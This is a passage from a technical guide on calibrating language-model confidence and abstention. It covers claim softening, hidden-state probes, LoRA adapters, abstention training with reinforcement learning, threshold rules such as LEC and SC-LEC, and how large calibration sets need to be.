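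A score that tests whether a document implies the claim should work better. Chen and colleagues used a small entailment model, which is trained for this test, and its scores matched or beat those from much larger language models. They estimate that it uses more than 100 times less computation, although their figures for a single call to gpt-oss-20b imply about 30 times less. Larger language models were not reliably better at scoring claims than small ones. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several replies helped.

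### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

A model that assigns low confidence to someone's exact date of birth may still get the year right. Softening the claim to give only the year can keep information that deleting it would lose.

Conformal Linguistic Calibration, from Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), softens answers that make a single claim. The system samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It then builds a set, starting with the most common answer and adding similar ones until the set contains a chosen share of the samples. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because neighboring years are easier to describe in one phrase. A model then writes a claim that covers every answer in the set and excludes the rest. A larger share gives a vaguer claim that is more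 likely to be true.

The developer uses Learn then Test to choose the share that meets an accuracy target. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B's answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and to 4,289 questions from Natural Questions. They calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Accuracy on the test halves met the targets without exceeding them by much. When the researchers instead told the model to be less specific until it reached a given confidence, it often replaced names with "someone", and its accuracy did not match the confidence requested.

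Jiang and colleagues' grading accepted any vague claim consistent with the right answer, so high accuracy doesn't mean the claims were useful. They also trained a model to do the rewriting directly. At moderate confidence, it changed a birth date of May 8, 1994 to the year 1994. At a higher confidence level, its rewrite gave the reader almost no information, saying only that the person was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

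In selective abstraction, a method from Goren and colleagues, the model outputs a confidence score for each claim in a long answer. It then writes a series of increasingly vague versions of any claim that scores below a threshold. For example, "born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The model scores each version, and the system uses the most specific one that scores above the threshold. If none does, the system drops the claim.

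To measure how much information a version keeps, the researchers count how many entities it fits:

information = 1 − log(entities that fit the claim) / log(all entities of that kind).

Goren and colleagues used Wikidata, which lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. They call the share of information kept "coverage", which differs from the share of questions answered.

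They tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 questions about other subjects, and compared methods by the area under the curve of error rate against information kept. On average, their method's area was 21% smaller than deletion's for the biographies and 13% smaller for the other questions. It was only 7% to 8% smaller than that of a simpler method, in which the model freely rewrites each doubtful claim once, so the simpler method may be enough for many products.

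Very high thresholds still produce uninformative text. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the claims were wrong. A threshold of 75 reduced the error rate to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and the text now included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

To choose a threshold for a target error rate, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which each calibration claim becomes correct, then takes a quantile of these thresholds. Goren and colleagues calibrated on a random 30% of the prompts and repeated this 100 times for each model and dataset. The average error rate was close to the target, with some variation between runs.

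This target limits the share of false claims, which makes it much weaker than conformal factuality's target. A 50-claim biography could meet a 10% target with five errors in it, whereas a 90% target under conformal factuality would allow at most one biography in ten to contain any error. The guarantee also counts a dropped claim as correct and treats claims as exchangeable, so their order carries no information. But claims from one answer may well be wrong together, so, like near-duplicate questions, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims.

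In a test on ten biographies, the extra steps raised gpt-oss-20b's average response time from 8.5 seconds to about 80 seconds, even with the claims processed in parallel.

Whether softening makes an answer more useful depends on the model. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and softened answers, without labels showing which was which. It rated the softened answer better in 58 pairs, the original better in 21, and the two equal in 21. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, the softened answer won only 3 of 20 comparisons and lost 12, often because both versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Yet on the biographies, softening had its largest improvement over deletion with GPT-5.2, at 36%. Beating deletion doesn't show that the answers needed changing, so a developer should compare the softened answers with the originals before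 adding this step to a strong model.

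## Training the model on a small set of graded answers

Corrections and thresholds normally don't change how a confidence score ranks answers. If the score ranks them poorly, the developer needs a better one, which can be trained on graded answers.

In the running example, a developer who accepts an observed error rate of 10% can answer only the top group, which is 40% of questions. A score that ranked all 146 right answers above the 54 wrong ones would let the system give 162 answers, 16 of them wrong, or 81% coverage. Better ranking could therefore raise coverage by at most 41 percentage points. Training isn't worth the effort if this possible gain is small.

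Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured what training adds to a correction. They asked models whether the available evidence was enough to answer a question, and used the probability of the token for "answer" as the confidence score. On records of emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases, Kimi K2.6 had a Brier score of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.686. Correcting the scores with Platt scaling cut the Brier score to 0.124 but left the AUROC unchanged. Training the model to predict how often its own answers were right brought the Brier score to 0.105 and the AUROC to 0.844, so the correction alone achieved most of the improvement in the Brier score.

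The training methods differ in how many numbers they adjust. A simple probe adjusts a few thousand, all outside the model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, can add millions inside it. Training a model to say "I don't know" can change all of its billions of weights.

### A probe on frozen hidden states

The simplest probe needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the hidden states of six open models at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ_right) and for those it got wrong (μ_wrong). A new question with hidden state h then has the score

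(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ_right − μ_wrong

and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is positive when h lies on the side of the right answers. It isn't a probability, so a developer who wants to display it has to correct it first, for example with Platt scaling.

For Llama 3.3 70B, this score had an AUROC of 0.83 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.58 for verbalized confidence. Across the models, as few as 160 graded answers gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. But the researchers had already used another 10,000 graded answers to choose which layer to read. A developer with only 160 could use a layer somewhat past the middle, since performance leveled off around that point in every model.

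The probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities and birth years. It performed close to chance on grade-school math, so a math product needs a probe trained on math.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier that used only the text of the question, not the model's hidden states. It beat the probe on new trivia questions for five of the six models, although it usually did worse on other subjects. A probe that does well on familiar kinds of questions may therefore have learned little more than which questions are hard.

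Studies from 2026 differ on how much hidden states add, largely because they compare them with different baselines. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.66 for prompt length, a weak baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used stronger baselines, including question category, and the probe's accuracy was at most about 3 points higher, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to signals from the model's output. This raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model, but by less than 0.005 on a task where the output signals were already close to perfect.

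Before training a probe, a developer should fit a logistic regression to easily obtained information, such as the model's stated confidence and the question's subject and length. The probe is worth keeping only if it beats that regression on new answers.

### An adapter that predicts correctness

An adapter changes the model's hidden states, whereas a probe can only use what they already contain. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves all 16.8 million numbers unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, for a total of 65,536 numbers. The model then computes with W + BA, where BA is scaled by a constant. The developer can keep the model's answers the same by switching the adapter on only when the model scores them.

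Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, showed that this can work with about 1,000 graded answers. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and compared three designs:

- **Probe.** A small neural network reads the last layer's hidden state after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. The model stays frozen.
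- **LoRA.** The same network reads hidden states that an adapter has changed.
- **LoRA + Prompt.** A prompt asks whether the proposed answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and the adapter learns to predict the right token. The score is the probability of "ii", so this is a trained version of P(True).

The training set had about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 public datasets, and the researchers held out 2,000 answers for temperature scaling. They tested on MMLU, which was not one of the 16, both as multiple choice and in an open-ended version without the answer options.

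On multiple-choice questions, even the probe beat the untrained scores. On open-ended questions, good results required the adapter and the prompt together. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated on these questions but ranked answers poorly. Verbalized confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained designs did, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

Kapoor and colleagues then cut the training set to as few as 200 answers. About 1,000 answers were enough to beat the simpler scores and were "almost as valuable" as 20,000. The gains slowed after about 5,000. The main calibration results also depend on the 2,000 answers used for temperature scaling, so a developer who trains on 1,000 needs additional answers for that step.

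GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. Across five subjects, accuracy under its grades differed from accuracy under human grades by 8.7 points on average, and by almost 15 points in anatomy and math. The trained scores therefore partly predict GPT-3.5 Turbo's grading mistakes.

Training a model only to predict correctness can also move it far from its original state. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

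loss = correctness loss + κ × JS(p, q).

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the trained model assign to the tokens of the answer, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they differ more. Averaged over the six models, the penalty lowered ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so it improves calibration far more than ranking.

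The trained scores carried over to new subjects. The training data contained almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest. When trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, it beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. On coding tasks, the trained scores were better than untrained P(True) at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but they were poorly calibrated. Mistral 7B's AUROC rose from 66% to 85%, but its ECE was still 21%. For Llama 2 7B, which solved only 3% of the tasks, AUROC rose from 57% to 80% while ECE got worse, from 41% to 46%.

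Some of the gain came from recognizing hard questions, as with the text classifier. When the researchers replaced the model's answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones but kept the original grades, the adapter could learn only from the questions. It still matched the probe, though it did much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. Mistral 7B also predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did, so a developer can train an open model to score the answers of a commercial model whose weights are unavailable.

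In a study, 181 participants relied on the answers more when the trained score was high and less when it was low. Showing the scores mainly helped the weakest participants and had little effect on average accuracy.

Later work supports using adapters on newer models. Li and colleagues found that LoRA improved the ranking for Kimi K2.6 on all three of their datasets. Later results give less support to the finding that frozen hidden states are usually too weak for open-ended questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scores on open-ended factual questions, and a probe was the most consistently strong. Part of the difference is probably that this probe was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, while the 2024 probe was trained on 16 other datasets and tested on MMLU.

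### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

A developer can also train the model to make the decision itself. R-Tuning (2024) first asks the model every training question and grades its answers. It then fine-tunes the model to write the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A system can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention.

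*TruthRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and learns to favor those with higher rewards. A right answer gets a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for that question from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If the model gives four wrong answers to a question and abstains once, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the abstention gets +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. The model therefore learns to abstain on similar questions.

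If abstentions instead earned −1, like wrong answers, all five attempts would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. On a question with four right answers and one abstention, it would learn to abstain less. Training would therefore only discourage abstention. In *TruthRL*, the abstention rate quickly fell to almost zero with this binary reward.

*UCPO* (2026) keeps the three outcomes but varies the incentive to abstain as training proceeds, instead of holding it constant. It raised average accuracy on answered questions from 72% to 80% for Qwen3-8B and from 77% to 87% for Qwen3-32B. This measure can rise simply because a model answers fewer questions.

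The same problem affects the comparison with R-Tuning in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026). The paper's method samples five answers to each training question. If all five are wrong, it trains the model to write an "I don't know" token after the reference answer. Otherwise it trains on the reference answer alone, giving more weight to questions the model got right more often. On questions from HaluEval, a test of hallucination, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way flagged 11.4% of its right answers as unknown, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning. But the published figures imply that it also left more answers unflagged (57%, compared with 22% for R-Tuning) and that more of those unflagged answers were wrong (54%, compared with 33%). Because the two methods abstain at such different rates, these figures do not show which one is better at picking out wrong answers.

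### Trained abstention and thresholds at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by setting a threshold so that it answered exactly as many questions as the trained model did. They then divided any difference in errors into two parts. For a coverage c, the selective error rate is

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis,

where r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans measures better answering: the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right ones it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures better abstaining and is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

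In the running example, the system answers 70% of questions and withholds the other 60, of which 31 would have been wrong. G_ans is zero because the answers haven't changed, and G_dis is 31/60, or 0.517. The error rate on answered questions is therefore 0.27/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.517, or 16.4%, as before. Correcting seven of the remaining errors would reduce this rate by 5 percentage points, as would using a better score that withheld seven more wrong answers in place of right ones.

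The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions. When TruthRL abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.29% of the time. A threshold on semantic entropy, which requires no training, scored 84.64% on the same measure, compared with 74.84% for P(True) and 59.47% for answer-token probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 points.

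This suggested training the model only to answer correctly and using a threshold to decide when it should abstain. The researchers call this method TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The table shows selective error rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Each row compares the methods at equal coverage.

| Trained method | Mean coverage | Trained method's error rate | Original model, semantic entropy threshold | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
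|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The result against TruthRL was closer to a tie. Over three versions of TruthRL, TAPS with a probe had a mean error rate 1.5 points lower and won 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the reasoning model, and TAPS was slightly worse on average on the other two models.

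The true error rates are probably lower than those in the table. In a check of 300 outputs, the judge model failed 25 correct answers and passed only one that it should have failed.

Accuracy training also often weakened the untrained scores, especially for Llama, where semantic entropy, P(True) and answer-token probability lost much of their ability to rank answers. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who fine-tunes a model for any reason should compare the scores again afterwards.

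### Why trained abstention is hard to adjust

A developer can change a threshold at any time, but a model trained to abstain decides whether to answer as it writes. When it writes "I don't know", there is no answer to show users if the developer later wants a more permissive rule.

When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL separately with abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings. For Qwen3 8B on trivia questions, it was 77%, 78% and 79%. In theory, the reward for abstaining should control how often the model answers. Under the cost rule, a model that earns r for abstaining should answer when its chance of being right is at least (1 + r)/2, so the three rewards correspond to thresholds of 75%, 50% and 25%.

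They also tried lower rewards for abstaining with Qwen2.5 7B. At −1, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage fell sharply, and raising the reward further changed it little. The way GRPO normalizes rewards probably explains part of this. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of +2 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9. Any reward above −1 therefore encourages abstention equally strongly in such groups.

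The developer can add a threshold to a model trained with TruthRL, but this can only make the model withhold more answers. In a test with Qwen3 8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage. Methods that train the model to write an answer before the flag are easier to adjust. With R-Tuning, for example, a developer who has token probabilities could set a threshold on the probability of "sure".

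### Training verbalized confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train the number that a model states. A method called RLCR uses the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this training works less well than it should because models start out stating only a few high confidence numbers. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. The model learns only from numbers it tries, and Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that training pushes it toward or away from a number with a strength at most proportional to how often it states that number. The model therefore hardly becomes more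 likely to state a low number, even when that number would earn a better reward.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each training question. Each answer's target confidence is the average of its own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 were right, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The method then draws equal numbers of examples from each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from every answer but the reasoning only from right ones.

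The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on math. Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks.

| Training | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| CalibSFT | 14.2 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| RLCR | 14.5 | 82.4 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 | 86.3 | 18.2 | 71.3 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE on questions outside math but made the ranking worse. With a few hundred graded answers from the new subject, Platt scaling could probably have lowered the ECE without harming the ranking. The gain in AUROC from both stages together is the stronger reason to train verbalized confidence. That gain was about 14 points on math but under 6 on other questions.

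### How many grades each method takes

Several of these methods need far more grades than a typical calibration set contains.

| Result | Graded answers used |
|---|---|
| Probe, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 160 to 48,540, plus 10,000 to choose the layer |
| Adapter, Kapoor and colleagues | 200 to 20,000, plus 2,000 for temperature scaling |
| Probe in TAPS, Zhang and colleagues | 5,000 or 10,000 for each model and dataset |
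| "I don't know" token, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | Five for each of about 8,000 questions |
| CalibSFT, Wang and colleagues | 50 for each training question, before reinforcement learning |
| TruthRL and accuracy training, Zhang and colleagues | Up to about 400,000 for each model and dataset |

The last figure comes from 10,000 questions, with five answers to each and eight passes through the data. People can't grade that many answers, so reinforcement learning is practical only when a model or an automatic check, such as unit tests, grades them.

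With 200 graded answers, the developer in the running example could try the probe based on two averages, or switch to semantic entropy, which needs no grades. The evidence for adapters is weak at that size, because they clearly outperform untrained scores only with about 1,000 answers or more. With 1,200 graded answers, the developer could train an adapter on 1,000 and use the other 200 to set the threshold, then grade a new test set.

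## Overfitting the calibration set and how large it must be

A correction or threshold fitted to 200 graded answers reflects chance features of those answers as well as the model's general tendencies. This overfitting makes the system look better on the calibration set than it will be on new questions. It happens when a correction has too many parameters for the data, when a threshold meets its target by luck, or when the developer uses the same answers to choose the prompt, the score and the threshold.

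### Corrections with too many numbers to fit

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whatever confidence it states, so the ideal correction sets every score to 80%. A developer who doesn't know this fits histogram binning to 40 graded answers, in ten bins of four, which replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. By chance, all four answers will be right in some bins and only two in others, so users will see 100% on some answers and 50% on others. The ECE on the 40 answers is zero because the corrected scores match the observed shares, but on new answers the corrected confidence misses the true accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on average.

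| Bins | Expected error on new answers, 40 graded | Expected error on new answers, 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 9.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 16.4 points | 7.0 points |

The expected error is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)k / n),

where p is the model's accuracy, k the number of bins and n the number of graded answers. To halve it, the developer needs a quarter as many bins or four times as many answers.

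In the running example, histogram binning with one bin per group had an ECE of zero on the 200 answers. If the true accuracies are close to the observed ones, such a correction will miss by about 4.5 points on new answers, still far less than the 14.8 points before correction.

Isotonic regression adapts the number of steps to the data, but when there are few answers, it can fit steps based on only two or three of them. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by fitting isotonic regression to calibration sets of different sizes. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA and tested each fit on 1,000 other questions.

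| Graded answers used for the fit | ECE on the test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2 |
| 10 | 23.9 |
| 25 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.3 |
| 250 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. The result was better with 50 answers than with 100, probably by chance. The remaining 6 points of ECE probably have little to do with the size of the calibration set, since doubling it from 500 to 1,000 changed nothing. When Wu and colleagues corrected the four other models with 1,000 answers, their ECE fell to between 1.5 and 3.6 points.

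The size test covers one model, one benchmark and one kind of correction, and the model's calibration was unusually easy to improve. The model was right on only about 12% of the questions, so a correction could remove most of the ECE by lowering every score to about 12%. A developer could estimate that figure from ten answers with an average error of about 8 points, a third of the error left by isotonic regression. A product whose model is right 90% of the time needs finer distinctions, and 50 answers will probably not be enough for those.

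Wu and colleagues also averaged the points that a system would earn under the penalty t / (1 − t) over all values of t from 0 to 1. Withholding every answer earns zero. When ten graded answers were used to correct the scores, the system averaged −0.072, so a developer would have done better to withhold everything. With 50 or more graded answers, the average was almost exactly zero. Even with 1,000, the corrected scores therefore identified hardly any answers worth giving on this benchmark.

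A correction that estimates only a few numbers needs little calibration data. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, corrected a different fault, the tendency of models to give certain options, such as "No", higher probability whatever the question. They subtract each option's average log-probability on the calibration set, so they estimate only two to four numbers. They tested 12 open models with calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size. About 100 questions gave stable results, and larger sets added little. Their calibration sets contained equal numbers of questions for each correct option, but a random sample of user questions may not be balanced this way.

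Fine-tuning adjusts far more numbers, and it can worsen calibration without lowering accuracy. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained Laya, the model that chooses among supplied options, on 143 examples. After the usual 12 updates, its ECE was 6.7 points. When they gave it as many updates as a set of 2,818 examples would receive, ECE rose to 20.6, while accuracy rose by 1.9 points, a difference that could be chance. With 564 examples, extra updates raised ECE from 5.3 to 13.1. The training software fits temperatures on held-back examples, but at the smallest size there were only 14 of them. Each result comes from one training run on synthetic data.

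### Thresholds that pass by luck

*LEC* (2025) proposes a threshold rule with a much smaller safety margin than the certified rule. It keeps a running error balance. With a 20% ceiling, each wrong answer that the system gives adds 0.8 to the balance and each right one subtracts 0.2, so one error uses up the credit from four right answers. For n answers with w errors, the balance is

w − αn.

The rule chooses the most permissive threshold at which the balance is −1 or lower. In the running example, the balances are −8, −5, +5 and +14 from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, so the system answers the top two groups, as it does under the plug-in rule.

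Like conformal abstention's guarantee, LEC's holds on average over many calibration sets. LEC's balance can rise or fall when the threshold loosens, whereas conformal abstention's count of wrong answers cannot fall. This invented sequence of answers, sorted from most to least confident, shows how the balance can change.

| Answers given | Wrong | Balance | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2.0 | Yes |
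| 11 | 1 | −1.2 | Yes |
| 12 | 2 | −0.4 | No |
| 13 | 2 | −0.6 | No |
| 14 | 2 | −0.8 | No |
| 15 | 2 | −1.0 | Yes |
| 16 | 3 | −0.2 | No |

The rule gives 15 answers because three correct ones happened to follow the two errors. If one of the three had been wrong, the rule would have stopped at 11. A search for the last threshold that passes tends to find thresholds where the error rate dipped by chance.

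*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* gives an exact counterexample to LEC's claimed guarantee. The counterexample uses a hypothetical model whose confidence score ranks answers in four bands.

| Questions, from most to least confident | Answers | True selective error rate if the system answers this band and all above it |
|---|---|---|
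| First 10% | All right | 0% |
| Next 10% | All wrong | 50% |
| Next 40% | All right | 16.7% |
| Last 40% | All wrong | 50% |

A threshold meets a 20% ceiling only if the system answers at most 12.5% of questions, or between 50% and 62.5%. With 25 calibration answers, LEC often misses these ranges. For example, if the sample contains few answers from the second band, the balance can stay low enough for the threshold to extend into the last band, where every answer is wrong.

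The paper calculates the result by enumerating all 3,276 ways 25 answers can fall into the four bands. LEC finds a passing threshold in 46% of calibration sets. Averaged over all sets, the system answers 26.0% of questions and gets 5.4% of all questions wrong, so 20.8% of the answers it gives are wrong.

The excess is small, but it shows a gap in LEC's proof. The proof assumes that a new question is interchangeable with the calibration answers even after the rule has fitted the threshold to them. The threshold depends on the calibration answers and not on the new question, so the average error rates on the two can differ.

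On real questions, LEC came close to its targets. The same paper tested it with four Qwen models, three sets of questions and five ceilings, averaging the results over 100 random splits. LEC's average error rate was above the ceiling in 21 of the 60 combinations, although *LEC* had reported rates consistently below it. At the 20% ceiling, three combinations went over, each by less than 0.3 percentage points. A developer with a single calibration set could still get a much higher error rate than these averages.

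### The price of protection

The paper's own method, SC-LEC, limits how far chance can move the threshold. The developer first uses a separate set of graded answers to certify a strict threshold with some margin. The developer can then use the final calibration set to loosen the threshold, but only enough to let in a limited number of additional answers. This limit assumes the worst case, in which every additional answer is wrong and carries a penalty of 0.8.

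In one example, the certified margin was 0.0806 per question and the final calibration set had 2,738 answers, so the limit was about 2,739 × 0.0806 / 0.8, which rounds down to 275 answers. The table shows some results at a 20% ceiling.

| Model and questions | LEC: coverage, error rate | Strict certified threshold | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, CommonsenseQA | 100%, 16.0% | 67%, 5.4% | 78%, 7.8% |
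| Qwen3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 95%, 20.0% | 54%, 7.1% | 61%, 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 100%, 10.4% | 81%, 4.1% | 93%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TriviaQA | 64%, 20.2% | 37%, 9.9% | 39%, 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 35%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

SC-LEC withheld 22% of answers in the first row even though the model could have answered every question and stayed under the ceiling. It also used 6,572 graded answers, compared with 2,738 for LEC. In the last row, certification succeeded in only 2 of 100 splits.

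Much of this loss in coverage occurs because the main version starts from the threshold with the largest certified margin, which is usually strict. When the researchers started from the most permissive certified threshold instead, coverage in the first row rose to almost 100%, with an error rate of 16.0%.

Learn then Test gave higher coverage than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 combinations, so it is the better choice for most products. Its protection depends on following the procedure exactly. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm neither divides δ by K nor stops at the first failure, so it can too often accept thresholds that did well only by chance.

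The SC-LEC paper uses an extreme example to show why a threshold that rarely passes is suspect. In the example, the confidence score is useless, and the true error rate is 40% against a ceiling of 20%. With 20 graded answers, the threshold passes only if all 20 are right, which happens about once in 27,000 tries. The certificate is valid, but when the system does answer, 40% of its answers are wrong.

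### Choosing everything on the same answers

Developers rarely test only one system. They may try several confidence prompts, scores, and thresholds, and keep the combination with the fewest errors. Suppose every combination has a true selective error rate of 16.4% and answers 140 of the calibration questions. The observed rates will vary around 16.4% with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If the results are independent, the lowest observed rate will average about 12.8% with five combinations and about 10.6% with 20.

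Combinations tried on the same questions share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. If half of the variance is common to all 20 combinations, the best observed rate will average about 12.3%. That is still 4 points too low, and the system has not improved.

Certification doesn't remove the problem if the developer certifies only the best-performing candidate. Suppose 12 unrelated candidates all have a true error rate at the ceiling, and each has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Thresholds on the same score tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance is usually lower, but the developer can't easily calculate it. Dividing δ by the number of candidates, including rejected prompts and scores, avoids the problem.

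Reuse can also happen across projects. The SC-LEC paper set aside separate questions for a final check, but it acknowledges earlier exploratory use of the benchmark, so the check was not completely independent. A company has the same problem if it tunes every new version of a product on the same 200 questions. After ten versions, the prompts may suit those questions particularly well, even if no single developer looked at the threshold results twice.

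### How many answers a ceiling requires

The minimum size of a calibration set follows from the chance of seeing no errors. If the true error rate is exactly α, then n answers contain no errors with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To certify the ceiling with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

A 5% ceiling requires 59 answers, and a 1% ceiling requires 299. Only answers above the threshold count, so if 40% of answers are above it, the developer has to grade about 148 to get 59.

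Every error raises the requirement, as the Clopper-Pearson bound shows.

| Errors among the answers given | 10% ceiling | 5% ceiling | 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The first row is a poor basis for planning because, even if the true error rate is 2.5%, half of a 5% ceiling, the chance that 59 answers contain no errors is only 22%. With 208 answers and up to five errors allowed, the chance of passing rises to 58%. At 40% coverage, getting those 208 answers requires grading 520.

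Testing more candidates also requires more answers. Dividing δ among 20 thresholds raises the minimum for a 5% ceiling from 59 answers to 117, and treating each of 500 observed scores as a candidate raises it to 180. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase.

Adding answers until the threshold passes is a less obvious form of reuse. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 5%, and the developer tests after 59 answers and, if the threshold fails, again after 93 and then 124. The table allows zero, one and two errors at these sizes. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 9.3%. A developer who wants to test three times should divide δ among the tests before starting.

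### How conformal results vary between calibration sets

The minimum sizes for conformal factuality, such as 19 answers for a 95% target, follow from a general limit. With n calibration examples, the lowest failure rate that a conformal method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that asks a model the same question several times, ranks the distinct answers by how often they occur, and keeps enough of the top ones that the set should contain an acceptable answer. One of its tests used 82 programming problems for calibration. The lowest failure rate it could guarantee was therefore 1/83, or 1.2%, so it could not guarantee 99% reliability whatever the results.

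Meeting the minimum size guarantees conformal coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain an acceptable answer) only on average over many calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is the position of the cut-off among the n sorted scores. The next table applies this to a 90% target.

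| Calibration examples | Range containing the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.6% to 96.0% | 11% |
| 100 | 84.8% to 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 88.4% to 91.5% | Almost zero |

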